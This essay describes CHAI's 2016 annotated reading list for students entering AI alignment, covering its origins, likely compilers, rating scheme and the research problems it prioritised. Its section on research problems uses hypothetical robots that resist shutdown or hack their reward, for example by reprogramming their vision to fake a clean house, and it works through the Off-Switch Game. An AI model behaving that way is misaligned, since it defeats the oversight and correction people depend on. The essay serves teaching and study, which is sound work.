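# The CHAI annotated bibliography: a reading list for students entering AI alignment

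## What the bibliography was and where it came from

CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* was a web page of readings for people who wanted to start research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that opened in August 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It put the page on its website around December 2016. The compilers sorted textbooks, lecture courses, papers and blog posts into fourteen categories, gave each entry a priority from 1 (highest) to 5, and commented on many entries in a sentence or two.

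CHAI called its goal human-compatible AI, or HCAI, which covers roughly what others call alignment. One of its examples is a robot told to keep the living room clean, which could do this very effectively by locking everyone out. People know an enormous number of rules against that sort of thing that they have never put into words, and a programmer cannot easily write them all down as mathematics.

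Many of the readings concern reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designer has to decide what earns the reward. If that decision leaves out something people care about, a more capable learner will be better at finding the omission.

The page was a form of field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training them, as opposed to doing the research itself. CHAI's main funder had field-building in mind from the start.

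### The centre behind the list

CHAI was about three months old when the list appeared. *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a one-line notice on the centre's website, is dated 29 August 2016. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, which granted $5,555,550 over five years, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). That is about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend in its first year, and the $7 million a year he had in mind for later. He had some other grants, but Open Philanthropy understood that he had committed most of that money or soon would.

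Russell was well known as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. His Berkeley colleagues at CHAI were Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan from computer science and Tom Griffiths from psychology and cognitive science. Four more computer scientists joined from Cornell and Michigan. Griffiths's presence may partly explain why a reading list for AI researchers had a category for cognitive science, though the subject also belonged to CHAI's research plan. To learn what people want by observing what they do, a machine needs some account of how people choose, including how they choose badly.

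In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, Conn (2016) explained that CHAI would train systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on their initial programming. Russell (2020) later set out the idea more fully in *Progress Report 2020*. In what he called the standard model of AI, the designer gives the machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In CHAI's alternative, the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer, but it starts out uncertain what that is and treats human behaviour as evidence. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person probably knows something it does not. Russell conceded that the machine loses this reason if it wrongly comes to believe that it knows people's preferences perfectly.

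Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding a centre as well as research. A centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would let those already working on it give it more time. A well-funded centre at a major university might also establish AI safety within mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression, from an unfinished study of how new fields start, that successful philanthropists very often fund new academic centres. They were not especially confident about CHAI, and gave a 50% chance that in two years it would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

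A public reading list fits the first of those reasons closely, although Open Philanthropy did not mention one among its plans for the money.

### What a newcomer faced in 2016

Andrew Critch was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI. Around the time of CHAI's launch, he wrote a recruiting post for his personal website called *Interested in AI Alignment?* He told students to apply to Berkeley for a PhD in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics, or for a postdoc in one of several other subjects, including economics, neuroscience and moral philosophy. He offered to help those who got in find a supervisor who supported alignment research, and to introduce them to others in Berkeley with similar interests.

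He wrote that he could not have confidently promised this two years earlier, when it was "pretty hard to find tenured faculty" who would take on a student for such work. Progress in machine learning and a lot of news coverage had since made senior academics more interested. Students would still have to be trailblazers, because nobody had thirty years' experience of the subject, and anyone who wanted to learn a discipline from someone who had mastered it should look elsewhere.

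Critch was advertising Berkeley, including its scenery, so his admissions about the field are more believable than his enthusiasm. The help he offered was also narrow. He had little time and said he was relying on Berkeley's admissions process to choose whom he would help. His offer of introductions did nothing for students in other cities, or for those who had not yet decided whether the subject was worth a PhD application.

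CHAI's first job advertisement, sent to a mailing list for AI researchers, sought postdoctoral researchers with a doctorate in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics and a strong publication record. Applicants "need not have done previous work on the AI control problem", and even a solid grasp of current AI methods was helpful but not required. The centre evidently expected to hire good technical people and have them learn about the control problem afterwards.

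The advertisement also contained a very short reading list of its own. It linked to four works:

- the paper by Russell's group on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine play a game for a shared reward that only the person knows
- a paper from an Oxford collaboration with Google DeepMind on systems that do not learn to avoid interruption
- a description of open safety problems from Google Brain
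- MIRI's research agenda

All four are in the bibliography. The contact for interested candidates was Critch.

### Earlier reading lists

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI, compiled an earlier reading list, the *AI Risk Bibliography*, in 2012. It had 89 entries. To be included in the forum draft, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a source had to discuss at some length either how likely the risk from AI was or what might be done about it. The draft left out most of the literature on machine ethics and began with Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper piece, "Darwin among the machines". A reader could learn from such a list who had worried about intelligent machines and why, but would have needed other books to begin technical work, starting with a machine learning textbook.

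MIRI's next list, published in February 2015, was much closer to research. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: An Annotated Bibliography*, a technical report by Nate Soares, was the last of eight papers that laid out the institute's research strategy: an agenda, six supporting papers and the bibliography. The announcement, *MIRI's technical agenda*, recommended reading the supporting papers first and then the bibliography, which listed further reading on each topic, up to the current state of research. One commenter was delighted to have it before starting a computer science course at Oxford. Another asked whether the mainstream AI community had taken any interest in the series. The reply was that a Future of Life Institute document on research priorities cited all of the papers except the bibliography, and that it was too early to say more.

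Soares's list was probably the better guide for someone who had already decided to work on MIRI's problems, but it was much less useful to a student who was still deciding what to work on.

Universities had meanwhile begun to teach the subject. Russell and Dragan gave a course on human-compatible AI at Berkeley in spring 2016. That autumn, the University of Washington held *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016), whose themes included AI safety, explainable AI and ethics. Participants met for fifty minutes a week, mostly to discuss recent papers. They began with a standing study panel's report on AI's long-term effects, followed by the Google Brain paper on safety problems. Students working alone don't have a teacher to supply the background and answer questions, as they would in a seminar.

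The CHAI list differed from its predecessors most obviously by starting with material unrelated to safety, including introductory lecture notes on machine learning, textbooks on logic and game theory, and well-known papers on image recognition and game-playing. The compilers explained that nobody knew how future AI systems would be designed, but that people working on their safety still needed a solid understanding of current methods. They also included machine ethics, which Muehlhauser had mostly excluded, and listed MIRI's mathematical papers alongside research from Berkeley, Google and elsewhere. A computer science student could start with familiar material and see how the unfamiliar work connected to it.

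The university's name probably helped too. A doctoral student who needs a sceptical professor's permission to work on an odd topic is better off with a list from Russell's centre than with one from a small non-profit promoting its own agenda. There is no record of any student using the list this way, but Open Philanthropy hoped its funding would bring this kind of respectability. MIRI helped write the list, however, so its inclusion of MIRI's research is not an independent academic endorsement.

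### Date and authorship

MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which went out on 13 December, is the firmest evidence of when the list appeared and who made it. In it, MIRI reported that it had joined "a number of AI safety researchers" in helping CHAI put the list together, but did not name them.

The usual date agrees with the newsletter. *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a page on the Timelines wiki first written by Issa Rice, lists the bibliography under December 2016, "around this time". The entry's only reference is to CHAI's website as it stood in February 2018, so it adds little to what MIRI had written at the time. The bibliography includes *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Russell's group that first went online on 24 November 2016, so the compilers were still adding entries in the last week of November unless they had seen a draft. They may well have seen one, since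 CHAI's own people wrote the paper. The list had reached outsiders by early 2017, when Jack Clark recommended "these 200 AI resources" from CHAI in *Issue 29* of his newsletter *Import AI* to readers who wanted to make up their own minds about AI safety.

It is less clear who compiled the bibliography. The surviving copy of the page, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gwern.net, has no date and doesn't name a compiler. Critch is the obvious candidate. According to Timelines, he took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI, which would connect him to both organisations named in the newsletter. Two entries in the list may also point to him. Both are for papers he co-wrote at MIRI, and they give his name only as "AC" but every other author's name in full. People often shorten their own names like that in a working document, but a colleague might do the same, and two other entries give "Andrew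 Critch" in full.

The choice of subjects also suggests a link to Critch's recruiting post, which invited applications from specialists in cognitive science, cybersecurity and moral philosophy. The bibliography has a category for each. The cybersecurity category contained only a note that entries were forthcoming, so someone thought the subject belonged there before anyone had found the readings. None of this is proof, and Russell's centre had its own reasons to care about at least two of the three subjects.

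Several people probably wrote the comments. One of them called a 2012 article on reinforcement learning "My favorite paper on safe exploration", though the page otherwise uses "we". The introduction to the category on designing rewards has both "behaviours" and "behaviors", and some comments in that category use British spellings such as "optimise", while most of the page is American. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, is sometimes listed as Benya. The category on robustness has two entries with the same three authors and the same year, apparently for a single paper, with quite different comments. A single careless editor could have produced some of this, but taken with MIRI's phrase "number of AI safety researchers", it looks more like the work of several people that nobody fully tidied.

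Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD at Berkeley, recalled in a grant proposal from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI, 2017) that she had created CHAI's website and used to manage it. She may well have put the bibliography online, but she did not mention it, and managing the website is no evidence that she chose the readings. By the time of the proposal, a web developer working for BERI, which gave practical help to safety researchers, had taken over the site and was making changes on request, often within a day. Anyone at CHAI could therefore have had the list revised quite easily in 2017, but the saved copy, whose newest entries are from 2016, doesn't show whether anyone did.

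The copy is also incomplete. On the original page, readers could choose how far down the priority ratings to look. Gwern's copy has titles and ratings only for entries rated 1 or 2. For the rest, it usually keeps the authors, the year and any comment, so a line may begin with a comma where the title should be. An informed reader can often identify the paper from these details, but can't tell whether it was rated 3, 4 or 5.

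## How the list was organised and ranked

A control near the top of the page set a priority threshold. A reader who set it to 1 saw only the top-rated entries, and could add lower-rated ones a level at a time. Each category also had its own control, so a student who already knew machine learning could hide most of the textbooks and still see every paper on transparency. Judging by the titles missing from the saved copy, the threshold was 2 when somebody saved the page, which may also have been the default.

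Every category opened with a paragraph on why the subject mattered, often with an example. For transparency, the compilers imagined a doctor who gets a surprising recommendation from a medical AI system. If the system can explain itself, the doctor is more likely to catch a rare but serious error.

The entries appeared below the introduction, grouped by type: course materials, published articles, unpublished articles, news and magazine articles, and blog posts. Students could see at once which papers had appeared in a journal or at a conference. The compilers gave the top rating to three unpublished papers and three blog posts, so it didn't depend on publication. They filed a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing under news and magazine articles, presumably because no other category fit better.

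The saved copy has 210 entries, counting repeats:

| Category | Subject | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical background | Probability, logic, game theory, theory of computation | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Introduction to AI/ML | Teaching material on AI and machine learning | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Prevailing methods in AI/ML | Important recent techniques | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity and AI | Hostile behaviour in digital systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
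| Broad perspectives on HCAI | Overviews of the problem | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Corrigibility | Systems that do not resist correction or shutdown | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Foundational work | New theory for reasoning about advanced AI | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Interactive AI | Human oversight while a system operates | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference inference | Learning what people want | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward engineering | Designing objectives that lead to good behaviour | 1 | 7 | 7 |
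| Robustness | Performing well in unfamiliar conditions | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Transparency | Helping people understand AI systems | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Cognitive science | Models of human beliefs and preferences | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Moral theory | Ethical questions for AI systems and their developers | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | | 24 | 80 | 106 |

CHAI warned readers that the categories were not meant to be "mutually exclusive or hierarchical", and that some problems might depend on each other. Corrigibility has its own category, for example, but the compilers suggested that it might be a special case of preference inference. They also thought that much of the work under interactive AI could go under transparency or reward engineering. The list still has some hierarchy, because the seven categories from corrigibility to transparency come under the heading "Open Technical Problems" and the last two come under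 "Social Science Perspectives", although one of those two, moral theory, is not usually classed as a social science.

At least two papers appear in more than one category. The paper on interruption from CHAI's first job advertisement, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is listed under corrigibility and robustness, with a rating below 2 in both. A paper by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, on proving mathematically that an AI system meets its specification, has a 2 under broad perspectives and a lower rating under robustness. Only the robustness entry has a comment, which suggests that two people added the same paper without noticing. A less likely explanation is that the compilers rated each work by its value to its category.

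The cybersecurity category had an introduction and a threshold control for filtering entries, but no entries. The compilers wanted readings on how powerful AI systems might attack or defend other systems, and on how weaknesses in existing infrastructure might leave AI systems open to attack and manipulation. It is unknown whether anyone ever added the "forthcoming" entries to the live page.

### The comments

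All 24 top-rated entries have a comment, while about a quarter of those rated 2 have none. Most comments summarise the work or list its topics, which a student could get from an abstract or a table of contents. The more useful ones give an opinion. One comment, on a paper about getting neural networks to represent their own uncertainty, ends with "Simple idea but very little work in this area", which helps a student looking for a thesis topic. Another compiler called Bill Joy's magazine essay on the dangers of new technology "Prescient, gloomy, and a bit rambling".

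Some comments are hard to reconcile with the ratings. A 2012 survey of ways to explain machine learning models to non-experts has a 1, though the compilers call it "mainly interesting for its bibliography". They gave a 2 to the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining an individual prediction by fitting a simpler model to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. A student with time for one paper would probably have learned more from the LIME paper, though the compilers may have thought the survey was a better introduction to the subject.

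### What a threshold of 1 left

Suppose a student in early 2017 set the threshold to 1. Of the 24 entries left, nine came from the first three categories and were prerequisites for research:

- Andrew Ng's machine learning lecture notes
- Ng's online course on the same subject
- Tommi Jaakkola's 2006 course on machine learning
- chapters 1 to 5 of *Deep Learning*, a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville
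- chapters 6 to 12 of the same book
- *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto
- David Silver's lecture course on reinforcement learning
- the introductory AI course by Pieter Abbeel and Dan Klein at Berkeley
- the 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton on classifying photographs with a deep neural network

A student who worked through all this would know how to train a model on examples, and why a model that fits its training examples perfectly may do badly on new ones. They would also understand how deep networks work, including convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences such as text.

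They would know reinforcement learning especially well. Sutton and Barto start with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The book moves on to Markov decision processes, in which an action affects the learner's next situation as well as its immediate reward, so the benefit of a good choice may come much later. It then covers several ways to find a good policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Some of these methods work when the learner has to discover the consequences of its actions by trying them.

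This was good preparation for much of the alignment research on the list, which was framed in terms of rewards and policies. Some of it is now out of date. The list predates the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an introductory reading group at MIT, now includes the transformer among the basics.

The nine entries also overlap a good deal. Three teach support vector machines, a method that separates two kinds of example by the widest possible margin, and four cover reinforcement learning. A beginner probably didn't need both of Ng's courses and Jaakkola's, but the compilers didn't mark any of them as alternatives.

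The gaps are more serious. Every textbook on logic, game theory, causality and information theory is rated 2 or lower, although some of the top-rated research depends on these subjects. The student would still see MIRI's paper on logical induction, which is about reasoning well with limited computing power, but no introduction to logic, and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but no course on the game theory behind it. Abbeel and Klein teach adversarial search, which chess programs use, but this helps little with a game in which both players want the same thing.

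Lowering the threshold to 2 solved this problem by adding 80 entries, for a total of 104. Lowering it only for theoretical background would have added just eight, but a student would first have had to know that the missing material was there.

Russell directed CHAI, but his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, got only a 2, with a comment that more than 1,300 universities used it. Abbeel and Klein's course covers much of the same ground, including search, planning under uncertainty and probabilistic models, and takes less time than reading such a long book. The compilers may also have thought that a future alignment researcher needed deep learning and reinforcement learning more urgently than a complete survey of AI.

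### The 80,000 Hours syllabus

The compilers probably drew some of these books from earlier reading lists. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) had already set out a course of background reading for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Jan Leike wrote it in August 2016 with contributions from several other researchers, about four months before the date Timelines gives for the bibliography. 80,000 Hours later sent readers to the CHAI list instead.

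The syllabus was for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people thinking of moving in from other fields. Leike also advised aspiring researchers to pick a thesis supervisor who had time for them over a famous one, and to prefer hard mathematical courses to applied ones. He said PhD students should first become expert in an established area such as machine learning, and perhaps turn to safety only in the last year or two.

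The bibliography includes 16 of the 19 textbooks in the syllabus. The other three are a book on probability and two on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for checking that hardware and software do what they should. Both lists recommend chapters 2 to 5 of Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, chapters 1 to 6 of Michael Nielsen's online book on neural networks, and chapters 1 to 17 of Russell's textbook. The syllabus has chapters 1 to 12 of *Deep Learning*, which the bibliography splits into two entries.

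Two good lists for the same readers would share many standard textbooks, and perhaps a few chapter ranges, but shared mistakes are harder to explain. Both lists misspell MacKay, who wrote *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms* (2003), as "McKay", a slip two people could easily make independently. But both also credit *Bayesian Data Analysis* (2013), by Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, to "Gelman and Rubin", leaving out four of the six authors, and both omit Jeffrey from *Computability and Logic* (2007), by Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey.

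It is less certain which list borrowed from the other, because 80,000 Hours edited the syllabus after 2016 and could in principle have copied from CHAI. But the wording of one entry suggests that CHAI copied from the syllabus. Both lists describe Nielsen's book as "more entry-level". In the syllabus it comes straight after *Deep Learning*, so the comparison is clear. In the bibliography it follows Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a general textbook on a wider subject, and the comparison doesn't make much sense.

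The entry for Russell's textbook has a similar oddity. The comment mentions learning, communicating and perceiving, but the recommended reading stops at chapter 17, and the 2010 edition covers those topics later. Stopping there made sense in Leike's syllabus, which used the book for classical AI and covered machine learning under other headings. Someone at CHAI probably took the chapter range from that syllabus and the description from elsewhere.

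Both could still have drawn on an older list. Leike might also have supplied the books as one of the unnamed researchers who helped CHAI. Several of his papers are in the bibliography.

If the compilers did start from the syllabus, their main contribution to the background reading was to rank it. Of the 16 shared textbooks, they gave two a 1, six a 2 and the other eight a lower rank. Those eight include all the shared books on statistics, game theory, logic, the theory of computation and formal methods. Leike had also treated the last three subjects as more remote, but he considered a solid grasp of statistics very useful for theoretical work. The compilers also added books, such as Judea Pearl's *Causality* and Roger Myerson's textbook on game theory, both ranked 2.

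### What a newcomer still had to work out

Even a rough ranking was valuable to a student facing 210 readings in a field with hardly any courses, because it let them skip most of the list. The ratings were much less helpful for deciding what to read first.

Within each group, the entries run from the highest rating to the lowest, regardless of difficulty. The second half of *Deep Learning* appears above the first, so a student who started at the top would have read about convolutional networks before reaching the chapters that review linear algebra. MIRI (2015) had done better in its own annotated bibliography, which listed the references on each topic in a sensible order for learning it. That was easier with six closely related topics than with fourteen categories, but the compilers could at least have suggested an order for the prerequisites.

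They also did not estimate how long each entry would take. The 24 top-rated entries include material from five whole courses and large parts of four books, along with 14 shorter works, so a blog post that takes an evening has the same rating as a semester of lectures. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, a more recent list from an AI safety organisation, also separates recommended readings from optional ones, but divides its core into four weeks of less than eight hours each. Its stars mark what to read with only about an hour to spare.

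The page had no exercises either. Many of the courses and textbooks had their own, but the alignment papers, which were most likely to confuse a beginner, came with nothing comparable. Leike had advised students to do plenty of exercises to make sure they understood a topic "instead of just thinking you understand it".

Most of what the CHAI list lacked appeared in a later course, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on AI safety and governance. Ngo divided the readings into eight weekly topics and gave a reading time for most of the core ones, with the times for the first week adding up to 75 minutes. He often assigned only a few sections of a long work, and participants prepared an exercise before meeting in small groups for an hour and a half. But Ngo aimed for a high-level understanding of alignment and sent people who wanted practical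 machine learning skills to other courses. CHAI's compilers were trying to prepare people for research, which no eight-week course could do on its own.

The compilers also did not explain the ratings. A high priority could mean that a work was important, easy to start with, or the best available on its subject. They introduced corrigibility as especially important for highly autonomous systems whose actions could affect the whole world, but gave no paper on it a 1, the top rating. A student could not tell whether they thought the existing papers were weak, too difficult for a beginner, or less urgent than the work on robustness, where four entries got a 1.

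## Which research problems and authors it put first

The bibliography listed seven categories of open technical problems after the prerequisites and general overviews. The compilers explained three of these categories with examples of a household robot failing in different ways.

### Corrigibility and the Off-Switch Game

A corrigible system does not resist correction or shutdown. The corrigibility category uses the example of a robot whose only objective is to clean the house. The robot is intelligent enough to realise that it can't clean once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist.

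CHAI listed only six works on this problem and gave two of them a rating of 2. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three co-authors looked for a way to change an agent's objective so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

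Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. The robot's options have these average values:

- acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting beats acting by 4, which is exactly the average loss she prevents by stopping the bad action.

The same holds for any other numbers. Let U be the value of the action to the human. If she knows U and chooses well, she gets U when it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

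E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For the same reason, free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

The argument depends on the human knowing something useful. If she decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot should act. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. This is less than the 2 from acting once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. For a robot that is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it should act without waiting if she is wrong more than 5% of the time.

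Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is completely certain what the human wants, waiting for the human to decide whether to switch it off is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. They thought this was sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Suppose a robot is certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −10. Waiting for a fallible human then looks like a risk with no benefit, even though this is when the human most needs the off switch to work. Russell conceded in 2020 that the paper was only a partial solution, because a machine with bad starting assumptions could end up in this position. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

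The game is also very simple. It has only one decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic. Researchers were still working on variants years later, including *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). The original paper was probably only a few weeks old when the list appeared, so a 2 was already a high rating.

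### Learning what people want

The robot that locks everyone out of the house to keep the living room clean is an example of a problem in preference inference. The best-known method at the time was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and computes what reward would explain it, on the assumption that she is acting sensibly.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning alone. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could start wanting coffee itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of helping that person. The harder problem is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

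"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a cooperative game in which only the human knows the reward. The human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two paperclips. The robot might reasonably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. But if she makes one of each, and the robot understands that she values the two almost equally, it will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her own turn is then worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

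This works only if the robot interprets her choice as she intended, which is much harder to arrange with real people. The games are also difficult to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) handled larger games, including a cooking task, but concluded that the method was still far from aligning machines with people in the real world.

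The other top-rated entry here was a blog post by Paul Christiano, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious system tries to learn what people ultimately want, and a narrow one learns what they want in a particular task. Christiano argued that the narrow version was more practical and that others had sometimes dismissed it too quickly.

### Rewards and human oversight

The example in the reward engineering category is a cleaning robot that earns its reward when its sensors show a clean house. A very intelligent robot might discover that its best strategy is to reprogram its vision to always show a spotless house. Getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. People can watch for it unless the system works too fast for them to follow or in ways they don't understand.

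Christiano wrote the only top-rated entry in this category and the only top-rated entry in interactive AI, which covers keeping people involved while a system operates. The interactive entry, *Approval-directed agents* (2014), proposes that a system should estimate how highly a person would rate each possible action "if she considered it at length", and take the one with the highest expected rating. A person who thought about it would presumably rate reprogramming the cameras poorly, even though the resulting picture would look excellent.

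Judging an action carefully can take a person a long time, and some actions may be too complicated for anyone to judge. *ALBA* (2016), the reward engineering entry, was Christiano's proposed solution. It starts with a system that people can supervise and uses it to help train a more capable one, which helps train the next. Each step has to make the system more capable without losing its alignment. The plan lacked a method for this essential part, and CHAI listed Christiano's post on it as an open problem.

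The compilers gave a 2 to TAMER, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's 2009 framework for training a system with rewards from a human overseer. It was less ambitious than ALBA, but a student could have started experimenting with it immediately.

### Robustness, transparency and theory

A robust system keeps working when its surroundings change, its instructions are faulty or its software has errors. The best starting point for a machine learning student was probably *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors. They also used a cleaning robot to explain their five problems:

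- **Negative side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it turns off its vision so that it won't find any mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what to throw away from an owner who can't check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office and now has to work in a factory.

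Reward hacking and scalable oversight would have fitted just as well under reward engineering. MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), also rated 1, sets out eight problems, some of them similar, such as "impact measures", which are ways to limit side effects. The other two top-rated entries were a survey of safe reinforcement learning and a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network classify it as something completely different.

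Transparency has 28 entries, the most of the seven technical categories. One of its two top-rated papers, by Karen Simonyan and colleagues, shows how to find the parts of a picture that most affect a network's classification. Many other entries have little to do with advanced AI, including two about a debugging tool called Whyline and one about explaining the characters in a US Army training simulation. The difference between 28 entries here and six on corrigibility therefore mostly reflects how much researchers had already published on each subject, rather than which problem the compilers thought more important.

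Foundational work had 20 entries, and MIRI researchers wrote or co-wrote seven of the nine rated 1 or 2. The compilers argued that theory could reduce the need for trial and error, which is valuable when testing a system is dangerous. The top-rated paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet had time to prove or disprove. It treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market. They are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The mathematics is impressive, but a student would have struggled to see how to use it to make the cleaning robot safer.

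The remaining three categories gave context. The top-rated broad perspectives were Alan Turing's radio talk, a 2008 chapter by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, and most of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Cognitive science had no top-rated entry, but two papers rated 2 deal with how people infer each other's desires from their actions, and a machine must do the same in preference inference. In moral theory, the compilers gave a 1 to *Moral Machines*, a book on putting human morality into a form a machine can follow.

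### Whose work came first

The bibliography gives 15 entries a priority of 1, not counting the prerequisites. Three are Christiano's blog posts, three are by MIRI authors, and one, the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is CHAI's own. Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so eight of the 15 came at least partly from him, MIRI or CHAI. The other seven are the Turing talk, Bostrom's book, the book on machine ethics, and four papers from mainstream machine learning.

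This is arguably a fair selection of rival approaches. MIRI wanted new mathematics for reasoning about very capable systems. Christiano wanted to train such systems with human judgement, using methods much like existing ones. Russell's group wanted to change what it meant for a machine to have an objective, and Amodei and his co-authors wanted problems that people could study experimentally straight away. CHAI also showed some restraint by giving its own research only one of the top places. It showed less restraint further down, where Russell or Abbeel co-wrote four of the eight works on preference inference rated 1 or 2.

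But the people involved were closely connected. MIRI helped make the list, and Critch, who had worked for both MIRI and CHAI, co-wrote two of MIRI's three top-rated entries. Christiano had written papers with MIRI researchers. Six of the 15 were unpublished papers or blog posts, so a student couldn't assume independent reviewers had checked them. This matters less for *Logical Induction*, whose proofs a mathematician can check, than for ALBA, where a reader could do little except judge whether the plan sounded plausible.

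The compilers seem to have been generous to Christiano, though so few people worked on alignment in 2016 that any list would have relied on a small circle. They gave all ten entries he wrote alone a 1 or a 2, and rated Orseau and Armstrong's conference paper on interruption lower in both places it appears. The approaches were different, but the compilers should have told students about their own closeness to some of the authors.

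### The categories and the field today

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), by the research firm Arb Research, is a useful comparison to CHAI's bibliography. It sorts about 800 links, mostly to work from the preceding year, into research agendas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, and the agendas match CHAI's categories only approximately.

| CHAI category | Entries in 2016 | Some close matches in 2025, with number of outputs |
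|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 6 | Theory of how advanced agents will behave (10), other corrigibility (9) |
| Foundational work | 20 | Agent foundations (10), agents that modify themselves (4) |
| Interactive AI | 5 | Debate between AI systems (6), weaker models supervising stronger ones (4) |
| Preference inference | 17 | Assistance games (5), written rules and values for models (11) |
| Reward engineering | 15 | Safer reinforcement learning (11), systems that settle for good enough (4) |
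| Robustness | 24 | Attacks on current models (57), safeguards against misuse (6) |
| Transparency | 28 | Reverse engineering of models (33), finding readable features inside them (44) |

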